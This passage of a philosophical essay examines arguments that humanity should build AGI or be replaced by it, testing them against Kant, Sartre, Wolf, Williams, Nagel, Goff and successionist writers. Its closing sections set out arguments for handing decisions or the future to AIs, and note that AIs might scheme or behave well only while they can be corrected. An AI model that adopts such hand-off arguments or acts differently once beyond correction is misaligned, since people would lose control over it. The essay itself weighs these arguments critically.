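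An older and stronger objection comes from Plato's *Euthyphro*. Either a purpose is worth fulfilling because God chose it, or God chose it because it was worth fulfilling. If God's choice is enough, moving gravel across a desert for eternity would be worthwhile if God had chosen it. If the purpose was already worthwhile, people had a reason to pursue it before anybody assigned it. Some theists answer that God is essentially good and would never choose a pointless purpose. *God's Goodness, Divine Purpose, and the Meaning of Life* (2022) argues that the idea of goodness behind this answer is incoherent. Even if that idea is coherent, the answer makes a plan's authority depend on its author's goodness, so it would not support a plan that came from an indifferent universe.

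### What would make a cosmic plan binding

Some parents have conceived a child partly so that cells from the umbilical cord could treat a sick brother or sister. Suppose such a child, now grown up, learns why her parents conceived her, and her brother is ill again and needs bone marrow. She has a strong reason to donate it, because he is her brother and may die. She would have the same reason if her parents had conceived her by accident. If he were well, her parents' purpose in conceiving her would give her no reason to donate.

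The same applies to a plan to produce AGI. Suppose physicists proved that someone had set up the universe so that humans would evolve and make AGI. To conclude that we ought to make it, we would still have to know that it was worth making, considering what it might do to us. If it was, we would have a reason to make it whether or not there was a plan.

Alternatively, we might owe the planner obedience. Someone else's instructions can give us duties, but usually because of some further fact about the relationship, as when a manager assigns work to an employee who has agreed to do it. Creating someone does not seem to be enough, since parents cannot choose their adult children's careers. Gratitude might give us some reason to help a creator who had been kind to us, but a patient owes the surgeon who saved her life thanks and perhaps a favour, not decades of service. We could also bind ourselves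 by freely promising to carry out the plan, although a promise to do something terrible would not oblige us to do it.

The planner's wishes could still matter as evidence. If a doctor with a good record prescribes a drug, her patient has reason to take it even before he understands how it works, because she knows more than he does and wants him to recover. Similarly, if a wise and benevolent creator wanted AGI, that would be a good reason to think making it was wise. A tendency in physics or evolution cannot give us this kind of evidence, because it involves neither knowledge of what is good for us nor concern for us.

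## Comparing rival accounts of human value and purpose

The engineer can reject both P5a and P5b and still want to know what makes a human life worth something. Philosophers have offered answers that do not appeal to entropy or natural selection. But these answers also need a bridge premise to get from facts to an ought, and it would be unfair to demand one from e/acc and not from Kant. For each account, we can ask which facts it relies on, what bridge premise it uses, and what it implies about making AGI or being replaced by it.

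### Kant on persons and on nature's plan

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant distinguishes between price and dignity. If something has a price, an equivalent can replace it. Someone who breaks a borrowed mug can buy another just like it, and the owner has lost nothing that matters. Nothing can replace a being with dignity. Kant thinks persons have dignity because they can set their own ends by reason and hold themselves to moral principles. He concludes that we must always treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, as an end and never merely as a means. A customer uses a baker as a means of getting bread, but not *merely* as a means, because the baker agrees to the sale. A slave owner does use people merely as a means, because they have not agreed to work for him.

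The philosopher Christine Korsgaard reconstructs Kant's argument roughly like this:

1. Ends such as learning the cello are worth pursuing only because someone has reasonably chosen them.
2. So anyone who thinks her own ends are worth pursuing must value the capacity to choose ends, since their worth comes from it.
3. Other people have the same capacity, so she must value it in them too.

The facts are about what people can do, and the bridge premise is that we must treat anything that can set its own ends as an end in itself. The first step in the argument for this premise is open to doubt. Relieving a toothache seems worthwhile because toothache hurts, whether or not anyone has chosen to relieve it. But the premise doesn't depend entirely on this argument, because it also explains why slavery would be wrong even if the slaves were well fed and building a hospital.

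Kant uses "humanity" here to mean the capacity to set ends, and he thinks any rational being would have the same standing as a person. An AGI that could set its own ends and recognise moral principles would therefore have dignity too, which would be a problem for a company that wanted to sell it. But this does not support replacing people with AGI. Creating a million beings with dignity does not make up for destroying one, because dignity has no equivalent. Kant also thinks we have duties to develop our talents and help others, but he leaves us a good deal of choice about how. Building a safe and useful AGI could be one way, and teaching children to read is another.

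Kant sounds more like a supporter of P4 when he writes about the species. In *Idea for a Universal History with a Cosmopolitan Aim* (1784), he supposes that nature intends every creature's capacities to develop fully. Human reason can't do this in one lifetime, so it has to develop over many generations. Kant thinks nature drives this development through people's "unsocial sociability", a wish to live among others combined with a wish to outdo them, and that it leads towards a just constitution and peace between states. He finds it strange that earlier generations should work for benefits that only the last will enjoy. A successionist might add that the last generation need not be human.

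But Kant did not claim to have discovered this plan. In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), he treats purposes in nature as a way of thinking that helps us make sense of living things, and denies that we can know nature really has them. He also writes that it makes no sense to ask what a moral being exists *for*, so people can't be merely a stage on the way to something else. Kant also doesn't base our duties on the plan. He thinks we ought to treat people justly even if history is moving away from justice, though believing in progress may encourage us to try.

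### Sartre's paper-knife

Jean-Paul Sartre denied that human beings were made according to a plan. In his 1945 lecture *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, he observes that a craftsman knows what a paper-knife is for before he makes it, so the knife's essence comes before its existence. Sartre argues that if there is no God, nobody had a use in mind for human beings before they existed, so people exist first and then make themselves into something by what they do.

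Sartre gives the example of a student who asked his advice during the German occupation of France. The student wanted to join the Free French forces in England, but his brother had been killed and his mother lived only for him. He could not tell from the Christian command to love his neighbour whether that meant his mother or his countrymen. Kant's principle did not help either, because both choices seemed to treat someone merely as a means. Sartre told him that he was free, and should choose. Sartre would presumably tell the engineer the same. If she said that evolution had settled the matter, he would accuse her of *bad faith*, pretending not to have a choice in order to avoid responsibility for it.

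Even if nothing gives us a purpose in advance, it does not follow that our choices create value. If someone freely chose to spend his life pulling the legs off insects, his choice would not make that life worthwhile. Sartre tries to limit what people can defensibly choose by arguing that anyone who wants freedom for herself must want it for others. That premise would count against forcing people to give way to machines. But a tyrant seems able to want freedom for himself alone without contradiction, so the premise needs more support than Sartre gives it.

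An AGI would start out like Sartre's paper-knife, since its makers would have a use in mind for it. If it could understand that use and reject it, it would be in a position he thought only humans could be in.

### Wolf and Metz on meaningful lives

Susan Wolf agrees that nobody assigns us a purpose but thinks we can be wrong about what is worth doing. In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010), she argues that a life has meaning when a person loves things that deserve to be loved and does something for them. She imagines that the gods who condemned Sisyphus to roll a stone uphill for ever also drug him so that he enjoys it more than anything else. He is now fulfilled, but his life still seems pointless. Conversely, Wolf thinks something is also missing from the life of a doctor who saves many lives but is bored by the work.

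Wolf starts from facts about what people love and do, and her bridge premise is that we have reason to care for what is worthwhile. She admits that she has no theory of what makes things worthwhile. This is a gap, because a successionist and a conservationist could both accept everything she writes and still disagree completely about AGI. But her account doesn't require a cosmic role. A researcher who loves her work could find meaning in building AGI if the result was worth having, and someone else could find it in restoring a polluted river.

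In *Meaning in Life* (2013), Metz proposes that a life gains meaning when someone uses reason to engage positively with fundamental conditions, which are those responsible for much else in human life. Einstein's physics, for example, explains a vast number of other facts, and Nelson Mandela's fight against apartheid changed the conditions in which millions of people lived.

Building AGI might rate extremely highly on this theory because AGI could affect nearly everything, though Metz excludes projects that degrade people by sacrificing them. He also counts opposing threats to those fundamental conditions as a source of meaning, so someone who stopped a dangerous AGI could have as meaningful a life as someone who built a safe one. Like Wolf's theory, Metz's evaluates individual lives and does not identify a purpose for humanity as a whole.

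### Williams on the point of view of the universe

In "The Human Prejudice", published posthumously in 2006, Bernard Williams argues that people who worry about humanity's cosmic importance often make the mistake of assuming there is a cosmic point of view. Nothing about us matters to the universe, because the universe is not the sort of thing to which anything matters. Williams thinks that people who conclude we are insignificant make the same mistake, since being insignificant to the universe would also require it to have a view of us, but we do matter to one another.

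If Williams is right, there is no "point of view of the universe" from which Sutton can ask listeners to see AI as the next stage, though people can imagine a very long history. P5a also loses much of its appeal if nature has no preferences for us to share.

Williams then imagines that aliens land on Earth. They are benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted, and after studying human history they conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. Some people are persuaded and side with the aliens. Williams thinks the right question to ask them is which side they are on. His bridge premise is that someone's being a fellow human can itself be a reason to protect him.

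Peter Singer objected that a racist could defend his loyalties in the same way, since people have asked "Which side are you on?" in many ethnic and religious conflicts. Williams had tried to answer this objection in advance. He observed that racists rarely offer "he's white" as a reason by itself and usually invent some further justification about intelligence or character, whereas "he's a human being" needs no further justification. That may be true of how people talk, but some racists have been willing to do without the further justification, and they were still wrong.

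A more modest version of Williams's view would survive the objection. Parents may save their own child from a fire before a stranger's, but they may not burn down a stranger's house to warm their own. Similarly, people could be entitled to refuse to make way for AI systems without being entitled to treat those systems however they like.

### Nagel and Goff on a universe with a direction

Nagel and Philip Goff hold that value is connected to how the universe works. Their view is closer to the argument for AGI than anything in Sartre or Williams, so we should ask exactly what it would take to get from their view to that argument.

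In *Mind and Cosmos* (2012), Nagel argues that physics and natural selection as we now understand them can't explain consciousness, reason or our knowledge of value. He tentatively suggests that there may be *teleological laws* as well as ordinary physical laws. When the ordinary laws allow a group of molecules several possible next steps, a teleological law would make the steps toward life and consciousness more probable than the ordinary laws alone would. No designer would be involved. Nagel describes our lives as part of the universe "gradually waking up".

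The philosopher of biology Elliott Sober objected that Nagel assumes remarkable facts must have been likely. A woman can explain how she met her husband on a delayed train without showing that they were bound to meet. Nobody has found molecules behaving as Nagel's proposed laws would require, so his hypothesis is also much more speculative than the thermodynamics that Jezos and bayeslord cite.

Suppose Nagel's hypothesis is true anyway. P5a infers goodness from nature's direction, whereas Nagel holds that nature tends towards life and mind partly because they are valuable. To claim his support, a defender of AGI would first have to show that AGI was valuable, which includes showing that it would be conscious and could recognise what is good. A universe full of unconscious calculators would not have "woken up" in Nagel's sense. She would also have to show that such a law requires our help,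 which is doubtful, since laws of nature do not normally depend on people choosing to help.

Goff's *Why? The Purpose of the Universe* (2023) relies partly on *fine-tuning*, the apparent fact that life is possible only because certain numbers in physics fall within narrow ranges. For example, when hydrogen fuses into helium, about 0.7% of its mass turns into energy. On the usual estimates, if the figure were 0.6%, the universe would contain almost nothing but hydrogen, and if it were 0.8%, hardly any hydrogen would be left to make water. Goff thinks such numbers are much more likely if something selected them because they allow for value. The selector might be a limited designer, a law like Nagel's, or the universe itself, if the universe is conscious.

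We can see how the argument works with made-up figures. Suppose someone starts by giving cosmic purpose a 1% chance. She thinks a suitable number has a 50% chance of arising if there is such a purpose and a 0.1% chance if there isn't. By Bayes' theorem, her probability for cosmic purpose should rise to

(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.83

The result depends heavily on figures that nobody knows how to estimate. Many physicists also prefer the explanation that there are vast numbers of universes with different physical constants, and that we find ourselves in one that allows life. Goff replies that this is like walking into a casino, seeing someone win repeatedly, and inferring that the other rooms must be full of players. Other philosophers reject the comparison, because we could not have observed a universe without life.

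Even at 83%, the calculation doesn't favor AGI over bacteria or people as the universe's purpose, because the universe would need water and stars to produce any of them. All three hypotheses predict the evidence about equally well, so the evidence doesn't change their relative probabilities. Goff suggests that contributing to a good cosmic purpose would make our lives more meaningful, but we would have to know the purpose to contribute to it. He is also a panpsychist, meaning he thinks consciousness is a basic feature of matter. This doesn't settle whether a computer would be conscious, because even if its particles have some simple form of experience, the machine as a whole may have none, like a heap of sand.

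| Account | Main facts | Bridge premise | On making AGI or being replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aristotle and Foot | What human beings need in order to live well | People have reason to be good human beings | Make AGI only if it helps people to live well |
| Theistic purpose | A creator had a purpose for us | We ought to fulfil a good creator's purpose | Depends on the purpose and whether it is good |
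| Kant | People can set ends by reason | Treat whatever can set ends as an end in itself | Making it is optional; no number of new minds justifies destroying people |
| Sartre | Nobody designed us, and we must choose | Whoever wants freedom must want it for others | A choice for which we are responsible |
| Wolf and Metz | What people love and accomplish | People have reason to engage with what is worthwhile | One possible source of meaning among many |
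| Williams | We matter to one another, and the universe has no view | Being human is itself a reason for humans to protect someone | People may refuse to be replaced |
| Nagel | Nature is biased towards life and mind | We have reason to promote value | Would favour AGI only if AGI had value of the right kind |
| Goff | Physics is fine-tuned for value | Contributing to a good cosmic purpose adds meaning | Would favour AGI only if we knew it served the purpose |

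### Who counts as a successionist

None of these accounts recommends that people die out for the sake of AI. AI successionists accept that outcome, and Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports on a gathering of them in New York in September 2025. Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, organised the symposium on how to build a "worthy successor" to humanity. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, along with people from think tanks that help shape American AI policy. Vox concludes that this is not a fringe view. Some attendees disagreed with successionism, including the former congressman Brad Carson, who told the room that he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, quoted in Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, thinks that few people hold the view but that they have a great deal of influence.

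The number depends partly on whom one counts. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that the label hides a larger group. These people reject replacement by machines that have no connection with us, but want to become something other than human by merging with computers or uploading their minds. Some of them hope ordinary humans would live alongside the new beings. Torres thinks this is implausible because the new beings would run everything and regard the rest of us as useless and expensive.

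The distinction is helpful, since someone can oppose successionism and still want a future with no biological humans in it. The prediction is less well supported. People keep nature reserves, though those where chimpanzees live are shrinking, and they support elderly relatives who no longer earn anything. Torres also includes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, while conceding that Amodei would probably never say in public that our species should die out. Amodei has written about longer lives and digital minds, but that is very different from wanting everyone else gone.

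Successionism may attract people for reasons unrelated to whether it is true. Someone who builds AI and fears that it will end humanity could relieve her discomfort by changing jobs, but it is easier to adopt a story in which the end of humanity is noble or inevitable and she is one of its heroes. This would help explain why the view appeals to people near the technology. It does not refute them, because a comforting belief can be true, and their opponents may likewise enjoy feeling that they alone have seen the danger. To judge whether successionists are right, we have to examine their reasons, which are of quite different kinds.

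### Arguments from a cosmic role

Some successionists argue much as thoughtfuhk does. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes Ginevra Davis's essay "The Silicon Man", which suggests that creating our successors might fulfil our purpose. Davis writes that "man evolved to mine the silicon", and compares humanity to a *bootloader*, the small program that starts a computer's main software and then hands over to it.

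Comparing humanity to a bootloader assumes P4, but no programmer designed humanity, and natural selection did not favour our ancestors for mining silicon. Davis would also need P5b, because a bootloader that could think, like the wolf in McDowell's example, could ask whether the main program was worth running.

Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, gave another argument of this type at a party in 2015. Tegmark recalls Page calling digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, an account that Futurism repeats. "Natural" corresponds to P2 and "desirable" to the conclusion, and P5a would connect them. Page might have had other reasons for thinking digital life desirable, but then the reference to cosmic evolution would add nothing to his argument.

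The cosmologist Martin Rees believes that humanity is a stepping stone from Darwinian life to designed life, according to the page for his interview with Faggella, *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*. In the title, however, stepping aside depends on whether the machines are conscious. If being a stepping stone were reason enough to step aside, it would not matter whether our successors were conscious.

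### The claim that AIs would live better

Faggella's own argument also turns on consciousness. In his essay *A Worthy Successor*, he describes a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that one would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. He thinks that it should be conscious and that it should be able to keep developing new powers and discovering new kinds of value. At the symposium, as Vox reports, he reasoned roughly as follows:

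1. Consciousness, which makes moral value possible, may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe.
2. Humanity carries this "flame" now, but it may not be the best carrier.
3. AI might carry it much further, and experience forms of bliss and value that we can't imagine.
4. So we should let AI do so.

This argument doesn't require P1 to P4. It would be just as good if entropy favoured nothing in particular and humanity had no function. It depends on a different bridge premise, that we should bring about as much as possible of what is valuable, whoever it belongs to. Many utilitarians accept something like this premise, and it deserves a serious answer.

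One answer is that the conclusion doesn't favour replacing anyone. Faggella's premises support human extinction only if we add that people and AIs could not both flourish, perhaps because they would compete for the same energy. But the galaxy has at least a hundred billion stars, so people could keep one of them and the AIs would lose very little.

We also don't know whether AIs would be conscious. Suppose someone puts the chance at 20% and expects that a future of conscious AIs would contain ten times as much value as ours. Replacing us would then double the expected value of the future (0.2 × 10 = 2, compared with 1), but it would also carry an 80% chance of leaving no value. Few people would take that bet, particularly if they could learn more by waiting. Faggella requires that a worthy successor be conscious, so he should presumably agree that nobody ought to hand the future over to AIs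 until we know how to tell whether they are conscious.

Scott Alexander would want more than consciousness before accepting AIs as humanity's successors. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, on Astral Codex Ten, he says he would be more willing to accept them if they were clearly separate individuals rather than a hive mind, and if they had art, philosophy and curiosity. Some curiosity would come with almost any goal. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would study physics to make more of them, but it might have no use for music. A researcher from one AI company required much less at the New York gathering. Vox reports that he did not mind if humans died out, because AIs had been trained on human writing and so our spirit would live on in them. The same reasoning would imply that killing a novelist does little harm if her books survive.

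The deeper disagreement is about the bridge premise, which treats people as containers of value that better ones could replace without loss. In Kant's terms, it gives people a price. The parents of a contented child would refuse to swap him for a happier one, and most of us would think less of them if they hesitated. *Why I am not a successionist* takes the same attitude to humanity's future. It prefers that our actual descendants spread to other planets, even if they did so more slowly and with less total welfare. It makes an exception if extinction is nearly certain anyway, because a good AI successor would then be better than nothing.

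Some people have objected that anyone who is glad that apes evolved into humans should also accept a much faster simulation of the same process. This shows that a preference for humanity over AI would be hard to base on biology alone, but the preference can rest on descent instead. If a family gradually changed over a thousand generations, whether in bodies or in computers, each generation would have raised the next. A system that a company trains in a data centre is not part of any family's line of descent, however intelligent it is.

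In Vox, the journalist Sigal Samuel objects that value is always value *to someone*, and that we are valuable to ourselves. Like Williams's argument, this is a good reply to Davis and Page. It is less effective against Faggella, because a blissful AI would be someone too, and its life would be valuable to it. The objection still shows that we needn't rank ourselves against such beings from a point of view that belongs to no one, and then defer to whichever ranks higher.

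### The claim that AIs would choose better

A different group wants AI to make the important decisions, while people go on living. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) gives the most developed argument for this. Bentham's Bulldog argues that evolution shaped us without regard to morality, whereas designers could give AIs as much compassion and honesty as they liked. AIs could also become far more intelligent than people and act quickly enough to deal with dangers that other AIs create. Again, the argument does not rely on a cosmic role. Bentham's Bulldog presents handing over to wise AIs as a further step in a familiar direction, since elected politicians already make most decisions for us.

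The AIs would have to meet some demanding conditions first. We would need strong evidence that they were not scheming, and they would have to be excellent at philosophy, be willing to change their minds, and do well at smaller tasks, such as running a company. People might also keep control of the solar system while AIs decided what to do with the rest of space. So this view is not successionism in the sense of accepting human extinction.

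Much of the case concerns what we would lose by staying in charge. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a world run on a reasonable compromise between moral theories would have less than 10% of the value of the best possible world, and that a world with no moral direction would have less than 10% of the value of the compromise. On these guesses, continuing as we are, without moral direction, would lose more than 99% of the value of the best possible world.

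But if so much depends on getting ethics right, getting it wrong is also more dangerous. *Totalism* measures how good a population is by adding up everyone's welfare. *Critical-level* theories count a life as an improvement only if its welfare is above a certain level. Suppose an AI creates a billion people with a welfare of 1 each. Under totalism, this is a gain of one billion. If the critical level is 5, each life counts as 1 − 5 = −4, for a total loss of four billion. Bentham's Bulldog uses these two theories to show how much people might miss. The same example shows that an AI efficiently pursuing the wrong theory could do more harm than people who never tried to optimise anything.

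The proposed safeguard is to test the AIs' philosophical ability, for instance by asking professional philosophers whether the AIs are better than the best humans. Philosophers could probably judge whether an AI argued well, but they would find it harder to judge whether its conclusions were true, because they disagree about what is true and a brilliant argument can start from a false premise. It also matters whether an AI that behaves well while people can correct it will still do so when they can't. Bentham's Bulldog claims that current systems are already nicer than people, but politeness in a chat is weak evidence of how anyone would use unlimited power.

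The comparison with elected politicians fails for the same reason. Voters can safely give a government power largely because they can remove it. One way of handing over power to AIs would be to give them the vote, and fairness might require this if they were conscious. But software is easy to copy, so whoever owned the computers might be able to create a majority by copying AIs.

Teslo asks how anyone could establish that a godlike AI was benevolent, and when most of humanity would get to consent. She also doubts that people living comfortably under such a ruler would still have ways of being useful to one another. Wolf's account of meaning suggests why that would be a loss. If AIs cured every disease and settled every dispute before people could try, we would still have things worth loving, but we could do much less for them. Friendship, music and raising children might be enough for many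 people. Bentham's Bulldog could fairly add that someone dying of a curable disease has lost more than a scientist with nothing left to discover.
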